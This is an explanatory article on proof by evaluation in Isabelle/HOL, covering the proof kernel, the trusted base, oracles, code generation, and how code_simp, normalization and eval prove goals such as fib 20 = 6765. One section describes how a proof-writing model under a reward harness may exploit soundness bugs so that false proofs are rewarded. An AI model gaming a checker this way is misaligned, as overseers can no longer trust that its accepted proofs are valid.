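# Proof by evaluation in Isabelle: eval, normalization, code_simp and the trusted base

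## What does it mean to prove a statement by computing it?

Proof by evaluation establishes a statement in a proof assistant by calculating it. A proof assistant is a program that lets people write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language and checks the proofs against the rules of a logic. A statement such as 127 × 43 = 5461 needs only a calculation, unlike the claim that there are infinitely many primes, which needs an argument. Computers calculate far faster than they check proofs about calculations. Isabelle, a proof assistant that dates from the 1980s, offers three methods of proof by evaluation, called code_simp, normalization and eval. With code_simp, the calculation is itself an ordinary proof, whereas with normalization and eval, Isabelle runs a program and accepts its answer without checking a proof of it. How much trust this requires depends on how Isabelle makes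 theorems.

### Theories, goals and proof methods

Isabelle supports several logics, but higher-order logic is by far the most important (Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel 2019, *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL*). Isabelle with this logic is called Isabelle/HOL. Every expression in higher-order logic has a type, such as number, truth value, list of numbers, or function from numbers to numbers, and general claims can be about functions as well as numbers. Function definitions look much like programs. Engineers used Isabelle/HOL to verify seL4, an entire operating-system kernel, and it was critical to Flyspeck, the project that checked Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres.

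Users write their work in files called theories. A theory holds definitions and lemmas, and it can build on other theories. When a user states a lemma, the statement becomes a goal, something still to prove. The proof text then calls proof methods, named procedures that solve the goal or replace it with simpler ones. The method simp, for example, rewrites a goal with known equations until nothing more applies. Here is a small theory fragment with a definition, a lemma and a one-word proof:

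```
fun fib :: "nat ⇒ nat" where
  "fib 0 = 0"
| "fib (Suc 0) = 1"
| "fib (Suc (Suc k)) = fib k + fib (Suc k)"
```

lemma "fib 20 = 6765"
  by eval
```

Here nat is the type of natural numbers, and Suc k means k + 1, the successor of k. The three equations define the Fibonacci numbers 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, where each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. The lemma is true. We are interested in the last line, and in what Isabelle has to do before it accepts "fib 20 = 6765" as a theorem.

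### Only the kernel can make a theorem

Procedures like simp are long and complicated, and their authors make mistakes. Isabelle guards against those mistakes with a 1970s design named after Edinburgh LCF, a proof assistant by Robin Milner. Paulson and colleagues write that this design puts the inference rules of the logic into a proof kernel with the "exclusive right to create theorems".

Milner enforced this right with abstract types, a feature of ML, the programming language in which he implemented the system. An abstract type's internal representation is hidden from the rest of the program. If a dictionary is an abstract type, for example, other code can look up, insert and delete entries through the functions provided, but it cannot change the underlying data directly. Milner made theorems an abstract type, called thm, and implemented the inference rules as the functions that return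 a thm. One rule takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B", or raises an error if its inputs do not fit this pattern. ML's type checker rejects any program that would create a thm in any other way.

Milner originally used an abstract type for theorems to save memory. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, recalls that the machine behind Milner's earlier prover at Stanford could address little more than one megabyte, and stored proofs filled it up. With an abstract type, proofs need not be stored, because a value of type thm holds a statement and can exist only if that statement was derived by the rules.

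Suppose someone writing a proof method gets the arithmetic wrong, so that the method tries to prove fib 20 = 6764. No sequence of calls to the kernel's functions returns that theorem, because no valid derivation of it exists. The method stops with an error, runs forever, or returns a different theorem. Because a faulty method cannot create a false theorem, Isabelle's developers can add elaborate search procedures without risking soundness, and it does not matter logically whether a person, a heuristic or a language model chose the steps.

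The kernel is the small part of Isabelle that alone may create theorems, by applying the rules of the logic. Paulson and colleagues note that this protection makes proof procedures harder to write in the LCF design, since each has to turn whatever it discovers into a series of kernel calls.

### The trusted base

The argument above assumed that the kernel is correct and that the ML compiler translated it faithfully. Schmalz, writing on the Isabelle mailing list, adds the ML libraries and the operating system to these assumptions. The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for an accepted theorem to follow from the logic and definitions. For an ordinary Isabelle proof, it consists of the kernel and the machinery that runs it. The simp method is outside the trusted base, however large its code.

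Even a small kernel can have bugs. In July 2026 the kernel of Lean, another widely used proof assistant, accepted a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known conjecture about a simple procedure on whole numbers. Lean (2026) reported in the release note for version 4.32.2 that the kernel's treatment of certain nested data types was incomplete, which let a malicious program bypass the type checker and "prove" anything. An independently written checker called nanoda did not have this bug, but the bogus proof passed that check too by exploiting an unrelated one. Isabelle has also had soundness bugs, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) acknowledges.

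Users can rely somewhat less on Isabelle's kernel by having Isabelle record a full proof term, a complete log of the inferences behind a theorem, and checking that log with a separate program. Roßkopf and Nipkow (2022) wrote such a checker and proved it correct in *A Formalization and Proof Checker for Isabelle’s Metalogic*. They call the checker inefficient, and most users never turn the recording on.

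Two further sources of error lie outside the trusted base as defined here, because they leave the theorem intact but mislead the reader about its meaning. One is misleading syntax, as in Schmalz's example of a user who configures Isabelle's parser to read "False" as "True". The other is a wrong definition, which Paulson considers the most important concern of all. If the definition above had begun with fib 0 = 1, then fib 20 = 10946 would be a valid theorem about a different function from the one intended. A soundness flaw, by contrast, lets the system accept a statement that does not follow from the logic and the definitions as they stand.

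### What fib 20 costs

How many steps does it take to compute fib 20 from the three equations? Computing fib 3 requires fib 1 and fib 2, and fib 2 requires fib 0 and fib 1 again, which makes five calls in all. In general, let C(n) be the number of calls needed for fib n when no result is reused. Then C(0) = C(1) = 1, and for larger n

C(n) = 1 + C(n − 1) + C(n − 2).

Adding 1 to both sides shows that C(n) + 1 obeys the Fibonacci rule, starting from 2 and 2. Hence C(n) = 2·F(n + 1) − 1, where F(n) is the n-th Fibonacci number. Since F(21) = 10,946, computing fib 20 takes 21,891 calls. Computing fib 30 takes 2,692,537.

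The definition is deliberately inefficient. Isabelle's library also has a Fibonacci function, for which Eberl (2016), in *More on Fibonacci numbers*, proved an equation that keeps track of the last two values. He registered this equation for Isabelle to use when it runs the function as a program, and with it fib 20 takes about twenty calls. Finding a better algorithm and proving it equivalent is often the best way to speed up a slow computation, and it requires no additional trust. But many computations are long even with a good algorithm, and the naive fib serves as an example of those.

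A compiled program handles 21,891 calls easily, but they are a burden for a proof by rewriting, because each call becomes a piece of logical derivation. To replace fib 20 by fib 18 + fib 19, the rewriting procedure finds the equation whose left-hand side matches, gets the instance with k = 18 from the kernel, uses the rules of equality to substitute the new expression into the surrounding formula, and links the result to the equations derived so far. Each of these is at least one kernel step and often several. Kumar's lecture on a verified compiler, *CakeML* (2015), gives a count for a toy example, a loop that adds 1 to a number until it reaches 2. The simplifier reported two rewrites, which took 216 primitive inferences. At the same ratio, the calls alone for fib 20 would take more than two million inferences. That is a very rough guess, since Kumar's example is in the style of HOL4, a relative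 of Isabelle, and the ratio will vary with the function. The additions require further inferences. By default, as Sternagel pointed out in 2018 to a user who was computing Fibonacci numbers, Isabelle computes with natural numbers in unary, so 6765 is represented as the successor function applied 6,765 times to zero.

Kumar regards the limit as fundamental because simplification, at best, resembles interpreting a program line by line, with each step passing through the kernel. It can still be useful, and the same lecture mentions running an entire compiler on its own source code this way, inside the logic, in about half an hour. But someone whose proof contains a thousand such calculations, or one calculation a thousand times as long, has a strong reason to use another method.

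### Running a program instead

Alternatively, Isabelle's code generator can translate the function and the goal into a program in a language such as Standard ML. Isabelle then compiles the program, runs it and reads the answer back. For fib 20 = 6765, the answer "true" comes back almost at once.

The program's output is a truth value, and the kernel has no inference rule that turns a program's output into a theorem. In Kumar's words, "this does not produce a proof", so someone has to assert the result as an axiom. Isabelle's mechanism for this is the oracle, which its implementation manual defines as "a function that produces axioms on the fly". A programmer gives the kernel a function that takes some input and returns a proposition. The kernel returns a function that takes the same input and returns that proposition as a theorem, without a derivation.

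Oracles are therefore a deliberate exception to the LCF design, and they are implemented in the same module as the rules they bypass. Paulson and Makarius list them alongside theorems and inference rules in the header of *Pure/thm.ML*, the kernel's source file. According to an older version of Isabelle's reference manual, the system guarantees only that the proposition an oracle asserts is well formed. An even earlier version, from the feature's first years in Isabelle, describes an oracle as a link to a "trusted external reasoner", where "trusted" refers to the user's attitude and not to anything the kernel has verified.

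The kernel records each use of an oracle in the theorem's derivation, with a tag that identifies the oracle. Any theorem that depends on this one also depends on the oracle. In a full proof term, the oracle step appears only as a constant, with no proof for a checker to replay.

Proving fib 20 = 6765 by running a program enlarges the trusted base, because the translation from definitions to program must be correct, and so must the execution of that program. Isabelle itself runs on an ML system, so users already trust part of this. An error here is worse than a wrong number. If a fault in the translation made the program confirm fib 20 = 6764, rewriting inside the kernel would still prove fib 20 = 6765. Together these give 6764 = 6765, which is a contradiction, and the rules of the logic derive every statement from a contradiction, so a single false theorem is enough to make everything provable.

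### Ground and symbolic computation

Only some goals can be proved this way. A program can compute a value for a ground term, which is a term without free variables. The term fib 20 is ground, and so is the whole equation fib 20 = 6765, whose value is True. The term fib (Suc (Suc k)) is not ground because k is free, so a program cannot evaluate it without a number for k. The simplifier can still rewrite it symbolically to fib k + fib (Suc k), leaving k as a variable. It routinely does this kind of rewriting, and normalization can do it too.

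Computation can generally prove a ground statement, which has no variables, while a general statement usually needs an argument. For example, running a program can prove that the list [1, 2, 0] keeps its length when one adds 1 to each element. The claim that every list keeps its length under every such element-by-element operation needs an induction, because it covers infinitely many lists and no number of computed examples will prove it. Binding the variable with "for all" does not help unless the range is finite, because a program can test each number below 20 but not every natural number.

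The evaluation of a ground term may also fail to terminate. Kumar's example is a loop that repeats as long as its number equals 0 and whose body leaves the number unchanged. It returns 1 when started at 1 but runs forever when started at 0, both as a program and by rewriting. In higher-order logic every function has a value on every input, so the loop started at 0 still denotes some number, but nobody can prove anything interesting about which one. Non-termination is harmless here because the proof attempt never finishes and so produces no theorem.

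### When a program collects the verdict

A human user who gets a surprising theorem from Isabelle will probably look again, but machine-learning systems that write proofs usually face a harness, the software that passes a model's proof to the checker and turns the result into a reward or a score. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a goal, the harness awards, say, 1 to each accepted proof and 0 to the rest, and training makes the model more likely to produce whatever earned a 1. Nobody has to read the proofs, which would hardly be possible at current volumes. Kaliszyk (2026), in *Formal Proof with LLMs*, reports 78,277 lines of Isabelle from language models in 19 active days. But if a fault in the trusted base lets a false statement through, its proof earns the same reward as a valid one, and training reinforces both. The model need not understand that it has found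 a fault, since one of its many attempts may hit it by chance. Models can also help people find such faults. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the Lean developers' account that the bogus Collatz disproof was produced with AI assistance.

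## How does Isabelle turn definitions into a program?

Isabelle can prove fib 20 = 6765 by running a program that its code generator builds from code equations, which are proved equations that can serve as program lines. Paulson and colleagues mention that the generated code can also be exported as ordinary software or run to find counterexamples to a conjecture.

Stefan Berghofer and Tobias Nipkow wrote the first generator in the early 2000s, as a compiler from part of higher-order logic to ML. Haftmann (2009), in *Code Generation from Specifications in Higher-Order Logic*, redesigned it so that several target languages could share most of the machinery, and for a while Isabelle contained both generators. The new one produced Standard ML, OCaml and Haskell, and later Scala. Stübinger and Hupel (2023) added Go in *Extending Isabelle/HOL's Code Generator with support for the Go programming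 language*, and Huber, Perera and Orchard (2026) added Python in *Python Code Generation for Isabelle/HOL*. Standard ML is the target that matters for proofs, because Isabelle itself runs in it.

### From theorems to program text

*Code generation from Isabelle/HOL theories* (Haftmann, Bulwahn and Nipkow, 2025) divides code generation into four stages. The generator collects raw code equations, preprocesses them, translates them to an intermediate language, and prints the result in the target language.

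A raw code equation is a theorem of the form f t₁ … tₙ ≡ t, with a call of the function f on the left and an expression for its value on the right. When a user defines fib with the command fun, Isabelle proves the three equations and registers them as code equations by default. The generator works from these theorems rather than the text the user typed. A user can therefore prove a different equation about fib, mark it with the attribute [code], and get a different program for the same function.

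Isabelle preprocesses code equations because a formula that is convenient in proofs may be a poor way to compute. In a proof, it is natural to write x ∈ set xs to state that x occurs in the list xs, where set xs is the set of the list's elements. A program doesn't need to build that set, so Isabelle's library contains a function member that searches the list directly, and a theorem that member xs x holds exactly when x ∈ set xs does. The preprocessor uses this theorem to replace x ∈ set xs with member xs x. By default it also replaces the test xs = [] with a function that checks for the empty list. Such rewriting can change the right-hand side of a code equation and the arguments on the left, but never the function at the head. More elaborate preprocessing steps take a whole list of theorems about a function and return another list.

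Every step so far turns theorems into theorems, so the kernel has checked each change. A badly chosen preprocessing rule can make the program slow or prevent the generator from producing one, but it cannot introduce a false equation. The command code_thms prints the preprocessed equations for a function and for every function it depends on.

The generator then translates the equations into a small functional language called Thingol, which has four kinds of statements. A data statement declares a datatype and its constructors, the functions that build its values, such as 0 and Suc for natural numbers. A fun statement defines a function by a list of equations. The class and inst statements deal with type classes, which the next subsection explains. On the left of a fun equation, each argument must be a pattern made of constructors and variables, and no variable may occur twice, so a theorem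 whose left side is f x x cannot become a fun equation.

Finally, a component called a serialiser prints the intermediate program in the syntax of the target language. For fib, the Standard ML text looks roughly like this:

```
datatype nat = Zero_nat | Suc of nat;

fun plus_nat Zero_nat k = k
  | plus_nat (Suc j) k = plus_nat j (Suc k);

fun fib Zero_nat = Zero_nat
  | fib (Suc Zero_nat) = Suc Zero_nat
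  | fib (Suc (Suc k)) = plus_nat (fib k) (fib (Suc k));
```

Translation and printing take place outside the logic. They produce data structures and text, and the kernel cannot check that ML text means the same as the equations it came from. A mistake in either could therefore make normalization or eval accept a false statement, but it cannot affect code_simp, which rewrites with the code equations inside the kernel. Haftmann and colleagues say that they keep the translation and printing layer as thin as possible to limit how much code users must trust. A later version of the chapter, Isabelle's *Theory Foundations*, also places this layer outside the logic.

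### Why the answers should be right

One can argue that the generated program is correct without formalising all of Standard ML, because the generator uses only a small part of the language, without side effects, in which a program can be read as a set of rewrite rules. For example, to evaluate fib 3, the program uses the third line of fib to replace the call with fib 1 + fib 2. That line came from a theorem, so fib 3 = fib 1 + fib 2 is an instance of the theorem. The program then replaces fib 2 with fib 0 + fib 1, and continues in this way until it returns 2. It keeps no record of these steps, but each corresponds to an inference that the kernel could have made, and linking these inferences gives a proof of fib 3 = 2.

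This property is called partial correctness. In Haftmann and Nipkow's *Code Generation via Higher-Order Rewrite Systems*, it means that if evaluating a term t in the target language terminates with a value v, then t = v is derivable from the equations of the intermediate program. The order in which the target language evaluates expressions does not matter, because any order yields a chain of valid equations.

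The property is "partial" because it covers only runs that finish. An equation doesn't specify whether a program terminates or how long it runs, so a true equation can be useless as a line of code. In an example on the Isabelle mailing list, Michel (2012) proved the trivial equation fib n = fib n and registered it as the code equation for fib. In the resulting program, calling fib makes the same call again, forever.

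### Type classes become extra arguments

The argument above relies on program lines that match code equations one to one. Type classes disturb this match. A type class is a collection of types that share certain operations and laws. A monoid, for example, is a type with an associative operation ⊗ and a neutral element 1. One can define powers for all monoids at once:

pow 0 a = 1
pow (Suc n) a = a ⊗ pow n a

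What ⊗ does depends on the type of a. In Isabelle, types are part of the terms, so an equation about ⊗ on natural numbers applies only where ⊗ has that type. Haskell has type classes of its own, and the generator can use them. Standard ML has none, so there the generator gives pow an additional argument, a record of the class's operations for one particular type. Programmers call such a record a dictionary. With some details left out, the result is:

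```
fun pow d Zero_nat a = neutral d
  | pow d (Suc n) a = mult d a (pow d n a);
```

To compute a power of 2, the program calls pow with the dictionary for natural numbers, which contains their multiplication and the number 1. The dictionary does not contain the law that ⊗ is associative. Isabelle required a proof of that law when the user declared the natural numbers to be a monoid, and the program does not need it to run. Similarly, a function that searches a list of elements of any type gets a dictionary with the equality test for that type.

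The translation with dictionaries changes the rewrite rules considerably. Where Isabelle replaces ⊗ on natural numbers by multiplication in a single step, the program first unfolds the dictionary and then selects an operation from it. Haftmann and Nipkow proved on paper that this makes no difference to the results. Let E be the equations of the intermediate program with type classes, let E′ be the equations after the translation, and let t′ be the translated form of a term t. Suppose that no two equations for a function overlap, meaning that no call matches both, that t is well-typed, and that r consists entirely of datatype constructors, as a finished result does. Then

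t rewrites to r with E if and only if t′ rewrites to r with E′.

The proof is for lazy evaluation, which computes an argument only when its value is needed. This loses no generality, because lazy evaluation reaches a result whenever the ML order does. Under this strategy, the step that selects an operation always comes directly after the step that unfolds the dictionary. Merging the two gives a single step that corresponds to exactly one step in the original program. Induction on the number of steps then gives the theorem.

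So the theorem covers one part of one stage, although probably the part where a subtle error was most likely. Haftmann and Nipkow expect it to hold for overlapping equations too, but did not prove that. They also did not prove that the translated program is well-typed, because the target language's compiler would reject an ill-typed program. They treat the remaining steps, from equations to the intermediate program and from there to the target language, as changes of syntax. The theorem is about the translation as described in the paper, not the ML code that implements it in Isabelle. Paulson and colleagues credit the proof with making the generator more reliable, but still count the generator among the parts that users must trust. A verified alternative exists for CakeML, a dialect of ML.

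### Missing cases become exceptions

The code equations for a function need not cover every input. Haftmann and colleagues use the example of a function that removes the first element of a queue and returns it. They prove equations only for non-empty queues. In the logic, the function still has some value for the empty queue, but the equations give no information about it. The generated ML function has no line for this case, so calling it with an empty queue raises an exception. In Go, the generated program ends with a panic, as Stübinger and Hupel explain.

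This fits partial correctness, since an exception is not a value and no equation follows from it. If a constant has no code equations at all, the generator will not normally produce a program that uses it. The user can override this by declaring that the constant raises an exception when the program reaches it. Isabelle/HOL does this by default for the constant `undefined`.

### Proving a faster program

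Eberl's faster version of fib keeps track of two values, and a user can obtain such a version by proving new code equations. Haftmann and colleagues start from an auxiliary function that returns two neighbouring Fibonacci numbers:

fib_step k = (fib (k + 1), fib k)

As it stands, this definition is no help, because it calls fib twice. But it implies two other equations:

fib_step 0 = (1, 0)
fib_step (Suc k) = (let (b, a) = fib_step k in (b + a, b))

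The second holds because b is fib (k + 1) and a is fib k, so their sum is fib (k + 2). Starting from 0, the function produces (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 2), (5, 3) and so on. The equations fib 0 = 0 and fib (Suc k) = fst (fib_step k) connect fib to this function, where fst takes the first component of a pair. Isabelle's simplifier proves all of these from the definitions. Once the user has marked them with [code], they replace the original equations in the generated program.

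The definition of fib is unchanged. Its three original equations are still theorems that the user can apply in proofs, and a result from the fast program is a result about the same function. If the user had made a mistake in the new equations, such as writing b + b instead of b + a, the proof would have failed and the program would not have changed.

The same technique works for data. Suppose a theory defines a queue as a single list, with new elements joining at the end. This is easy to reason about but slow to run, because the program walks the whole list to add an element. A faster representation uses two lists. AQueue xs ys stands for the queue ys followed by xs in reverse, so the program can add an element by putting it at the front of xs. The user defines AQueue in terms of the original queue, proves equations for the queue operations in terms of AQueue, and tells the generator to treat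 AQueue as the constructor.

In the logic, AQueue is not a constructor in the usual sense, since AQueue [3] [1, 2] and AQueue [3, 2] [1] are the same queue. The generator checks only that AQueue's type has the right form. According to Haftmann and Nipkow, this is enough because a data statement adds no equations to the program, and all the equations in the fun statements are proved. If another function still pattern-matches on the old constructor, code generation for it fails until the user proves a suitable equation.

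When several code equations match the same call, the first one decides, because ML tries the lines of a function from top to bottom. Until 2025 Isabelle put each newly declared equation in front of the earlier ones. In the tutorial from March of that year, for example, the lemma for fib_step begins with the case for 0, but the generated program begins with the case for Suc. In June, Haftmann (2025) announced in *Clarified semantics for adding code equations* that equations declared within a theory now keep their written order and supersede those from preceding theories. A temporary option restores the old order for theories that need it, which he expected to be very few. Because all the equations are theorems, their order cannot turn a correct answer into a wrong one, but it can affect speed and termination, for example when a general but slow equation comes before a fast one for a special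 case.

### Adaptation

Even with the faster equations, fib 20 takes longer than one would expect from its 20 calls of fib_step. The program represents numbers in unary, and plus_nat moves one Suc at a time from its first argument to its second. The first arguments of the 19 additions are F(1) to F(19), so the program moves F(1) + … + F(19) = F(21) − 1 = 10,945 Sucs in total. The target language could do each addition in one operation on its built-in integers, but the generator cannot infer that the ML symbol + means the same as addition in Isabelle.

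A user can declare an adaptation with the command code_printing, which takes a constant or type of the logic and a piece of target-language text. The serialiser then prints that text wherever the constant or type occurs. Without an adaptation for truth values, for example, the generator declares its own datatype with the values True and False and defines "and" as an ordinary function. Standard ML computes all arguments before it calls a function, so the condition xs ≠ [] ∧ hd xs = 0, where hd xs is the first element of xs, would raise an exception when xs is empty. ML's built-in operator andalso skips the second condition if the first is false, so an adaptation that prints "and" as andalso avoids the exception. It also makes the code easier to read.

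Isabelle does not require a proof that the text is right, and could not check one, because the meaning of ML is not part of the logic. Haftmann and colleagues call these declarations "completely axiomatic". Suppose a user mistypes `andalso` as `orelse`, ML's operator for "or". The program still compiles, because both operators have the same type, but it now evaluates the false statement "fib 20 = 6765 and fib 20 = 6764" to true. The partial correctness argument fails because no theorem justifies this step. A user can also add whole modules of handwritten code to the generated program. The compiler detects some mistakes, such as adapting a type but forgetting its constructors. Beyond that, according to Isabelle's *Theory Adaptation*, keeping the declarations consistent is "at the discretion of the user". Haftmann and colleagues advise users to import the library's adaptations and avoid writing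 their own.

For numbers, the library keeps the unproved part small. Its type integer is a copy of the mathematical integers, and adaptations print this type and its operations as the target language's built-in integers and operations. The theory Code_Target_Int uses proved equations to implement Isabelle's usual integers by this type, and Code_Target_Nat does the same for natural numbers. Built-in integers have no constructors 0 and Suc, so Code_Target_Nat makes the preprocessor remove patterns that use them. The equations for fib_step become one equation that tests whether the argument is 0 and otherwise continues with the argument minus 1. For users who want faster arithmetic without built-in integers, Code_Binary_Nat represents natural numbers in binary.

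The adaptations for integer still have to be right in every case. Isabelle's integers are unbounded, so they can't be implemented as fixed-size machine integers, which overflow. Isabelle/HOL defines a div 0 as 0, but Python raises an exception, so Huber and colleagues had to make their setup return 0. An exception would only have prevented a proof, whereas wrong rounding could lead to a false theorem. In Isabelle −7 div 2 is −4, but ML also has a division operator, quot, that rounds towards zero and returns −3. Users who never write an adaptation depend on such details too, because Isabelle/HOL's default setup already translates truth values and lists into those of the target language.

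## What do code_simp, normalization and eval do?

All three methods start from the preprocessed code equations for the functions in the goal. Only eval then uses the serialiser and its adaptations, so a mistyped `orelse` in an adaptation can spoil a proof by eval but not one by code_simp or normalization. We can follow each method on the goal fib 20 = 6765.

### code_simp rewrites inside the kernel

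The intermediate program stores each equation together with the theorem it came from. *Tools/Code/code_simp.ML* (Haftmann, 2021) implements code_simp by collecting these theorems and giving them to the simplifier as rewrite rules. The simplifier then rewrites fib 20 = 6765 like any other goal, and the kernel carries out every replacement. This produces a theorem that the goal is equivalent to True, and the goal follows from it.

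code_simp differs from plain simp mainly in its choice of rules. The simp method uses a large collection of lemmas that the library and the user have marked for simplification, and many of them are good for reasoning but not for calculating. code_simp starts from a very small set and adds the equations that a program for the goal would need. For type classes, it adds the equations that define each operation on a particular type, so it needs no dictionaries. Isabelle's *Theory HOL*, which defines the methods normalization and eval, also gives code_simp two rules that make it simplify the left side of an "and" or an "or" first. If the left side of an "and" simplifies to False, a code equation reduces the whole formula to False and the simplifier never simplifies the right side, which has the same effect as `andalso` in ML.

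The eval method runs generated code outside the kernel. code_simp runs no generated code, though people sometimes describe it as working the same way. Its source file declares no oracle, and the theorem it produces has an ordinary kernel derivation, so it does not enlarge the trusted base. Isabelle's *Evaluation*, a chapter of the code generator's manual, rates code_simp as the most trustworthy of the three.

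However, code_simp is slow. With the original definition of fib and unary numbers, the simplifier applies an equation for each of the 21,891 calls. It also performs 10,945 additions, which take one step for each of the 34,690 Sucs they move from one argument to the other, plus one final step per addition. In total, the simplifier applies equations 67,526 times before it compares the result with 6765. At the ratio in Kumar's example, these applications would take about seven million inferences. If the user has proved the equations for fib_step, about 11,000 applications are enough, because code_simp uses the new code equations just as a compiled program does.

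code_simp also works on goals with variables, because the simplifier can rewrite symbolically. When no more equations apply, it leaves the remaining goal for the next method, and it fails only if it could not change anything. A false goal such as fib 20 = 6764 becomes False, which no further method can prove.

### normalization runs a program on symbols

Normalization by evaluation reduces a term, which may contain variables, by running it as a program and converting the result back into a term. Variables are a difficulty because a compiled program needs concrete data. If fib is applied to a variable k, ML has no constructor to match against the patterns 0 and Suc.

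*Tools/nbe.ML* (Aehlig, Nipkow and Haftmann, 2025) solves this with one ML datatype, Univ, that represents values of every Isabelle type. Its constructor Const builds a named constant with a list of arguments, such as Suc applied to 0. BVar builds a variable, which may also have arguments. Abs builds a function as a closure, which contains an ML function, the arguments it has received so far and the number of arguments it still needs. DFree represents an unknown type-class dictionary.

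Isabelle compiles every code equation to ML functions on this datatype. For fib, they amount to the following, if we leave out type information and write names where the real program has numbers:

```
fun fib [Const (Zero, [])] = Const (Zero, [])
  | fib [Const (Suc, [Const (Zero, [])])] = Const (Suc, [Const (Zero, [])])
  | fib [Const (Suc, [Const (Suc, [k])])] =
      plus [fib [k], fib [Const (Suc, [k])]]
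  | fib [n] = Const (Fib, [n])
```

The first three lines are the code equations. The last line applies when none of them matches, and it returns the call itself as data. If n is a variable, the result is the symbol fib applied to that variable, and the program continues with this symbolic value, whereas an ordinary ML program would raise an exception.

The computation of fib 20 never reaches the last line. The program builds 6,765 nested Sucs, finds them equal to the right side of the goal, and returns the constant True. Isabelle then reads this value back as a term. A Const becomes an Isabelle constant applied to its arguments. ML can run a closure but cannot inspect its body, so Isabelle applies the closure to a fresh variable, reads back the result, and makes that the body of a new function term. It handles a goal's free variables the same way, by treating the goal as a function of them.

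Next, Isabelle restores the types. Each Const carries the types at which the program used it, and type inference fills in the rest, requiring the result to have the same type as the original term. If some type remains undetermined, Isabelle reports an error. The code for all this is intricate, and a fault in normalization was found as late as 2025.

The kernel has seen none of these steps. It receives the result through an oracle called normalization_by_evaluation, which takes the original term and asserts

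input ≡ result.

In our example this gives (fib 20 = 6765) ≡ True, and the theorem that True holds finishes the proof. A tool that calls normalization on fib 20 alone gets the theorem fib 20 ≡ 6765. The oracle can thus equate a term with any result that Isabelle reads back, so an error in reading back would be as serious as an error in the calculation.

Symbolic values make it possible to prove goals with variables. Aehlig and Nipkow (2024), in *Testing implementation of normalization by evaluation*, include this one:

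```
lemma "[a, b, c] @ xs = a # b # c # xs" by normalization
```

Here @ joins two lists and # puts an element at the front of a list. The equations for @ take the first list apart one element at a time. After three steps the left side is a # b # c # ([] @ xs), and since [] @ xs = xs, both sides are the same. The program does not need the value of xs. It would get stuck on xs @ [a, b, c], because xs is a variable and cannot be taken apart. With eval, Isabelle rejects the lemma before running anything, because it contains free variables.

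To finish this proof, the program has to detect that two symbolic values are equal. The equation x = x ⟷ True expresses this, but ML does not allow a variable to occur twice in a pattern. Isabelle/HOL therefore registers the equation with the attribute [code nbe], which makes it available to normalization only. The compiler renames the second x and adds a test that the two values are the same. The test compares constants, variables and their arguments one by one.

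Closures never pass this test, even if they come from the same text. Aehlig and Nipkow give an example whose goal uses map, which applies a function to every element of a list. Here the function takes any f and returns f True. The left side maps this function over the list [id, g, Not] joined to an unknown list fs. The right side joins the three results for id, g and Not to a call of map on fs alone. After normalization, both sides read True, g True, False, followed by the call of map on fs. That call contains a closure, so the program does not treat the two sides as equal. But normalization, like code_simp, can leave a changed goal behind. The rule method then closes it with the ordinary theorem that everything equals itself.

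The same attribute lets users add algebraic laws to normalization. The test theory defines an addition function add2 by recursion on its first argument, so add2 (add2 n m) k is stuck when n is unknown. Aehlig and Nipkow prove by induction that this term equals add2 n (add2 m k) and register the equation with [code nbe]. Standard ML could not use the equation directly, because its patterns can contain constructors but not calls of add2. Normalization can, because it represents a stuck call as a value of the universal datatype, which a pattern can match. The user still has to find the induction proof.

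To compare elements of an unknown type, as in the goal with [a, b, c], the program uses a type class called equal, which requires an operation that agrees with =. The type in the lemma could be any type, so it isn't known to belong to this class. Normalization therefore uses another oracle, triv_of_class, to assert that it does. It doesn't use this oracle for fib 20 = 6765, where all types are known.

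### eval accepts only the answer "true"

With eval, the serialiser prints the program as Standard ML text, and Isabelle compiles it with the ML compiler that Isabelle runs on. ML handles the data directly, without wrapping every value in a universal datatype.

A simpler version of eval could compute fib 20 in ML, get 6765, and assert fib 20 ≡ 6765. To state this equation, Isabelle would have to translate the ML value back into a term. If that translation were off by one, a correct calculation would give the false equation fib 20 ≡ 6764. Translating small numbers is easy, but users can choose how ML represents a type. If they represent a queue as a pair of lists, for example, someone has to specify which Isabelle term each pair stands for. Haftmann and colleagues call this part of the setup highly configurable and never assume that it is trustworthy.

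Isabelle avoids the problem by evaluating the whole proposition, so the comparison with 6765 takes place inside the program. This is called property conversion. Haftmann, in *Tools/Code/code_runtime.ML*, defines an ML datatype for the answer that has a single value, Holds. In outline, the program for our goal ends like this:

```
fun trueprop true = Holds;

trueprop (equal_nat (fib n20) n6765)
```

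The names n20 and n6765 stand for the two numbers. Isabelle distinguishes a truth value from a proposition that one can prove, and the function Trueprop turns the first into the second. Its only code equation, proved in Isabelle like any other, is Trueprop True ≡ holds, where holds is a constant that stands for a proved proposition. There is no equation for Trueprop False, so the program has no line for false.

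If the program returns Holds, an oracle called holds_by_evaluation produces the theorem P ≡ holds, where P is the proposition. Isabelle rewrites holds back to True, which proves the goal. For fib 20 = 6764, the comparison gives false, no line of trueprop matches, and ML raises an exception. Isabelle treats the exceptions Match, Bind and Fail as "no answer", and the oracle then produces only P ≡ P. This equation leaves the goal unchanged, so eval fails.

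The same rule covers functions with missing cases, such as a dequeue function with no case for the empty queue. Haftmann and colleagues call this the partiality principle. Any other exception aborts the proof attempt.

So eval never proves the negation of a goal it has found to be false. A user who wants the theorem fib 20 ≠ 6764 has to state it as the goal, which the program then evaluates to true. In the original version from November 2006, *added evaluation oracle* (Haftmann 2006), the oracle could assert that a formula was equal to True or False, depending on what the program returned. In the current version, the only new information the oracle can give the kernel is that a proposition holds.

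eval works only on the conclusion of a goal, which must contain no variables, and ignores the assumptions. For example, it fails to prove fib n = 6765 under the assumption n = 20, because n is a free variable in the conclusion. The user has to substitute 20 for n first, for instance with simp.

The methods eval and normalization prove largely the same ground goals. *Small examples for evaluation mechanisms* (Haftmann 2024) proves the same five lemmas with each, including Suc 0 ≠ Suc 1 and the statement that the first component of a certain pair is the empty list. For goals this small, the choice of method makes no practical difference to the user, but it determines which oracle the theorem depends on.

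### The value command proves nothing

Many users first meet evaluation through the `value` command. If they write `value "fib 20"`, Isabelle prints 6765 and its type. The command creates no theorem, so later proofs can't refer to its output. To use the result in a proof, users have to state `fib 20 = 6765` as a lemma and prove it with `code_simp`, `normalization` or `eval`.

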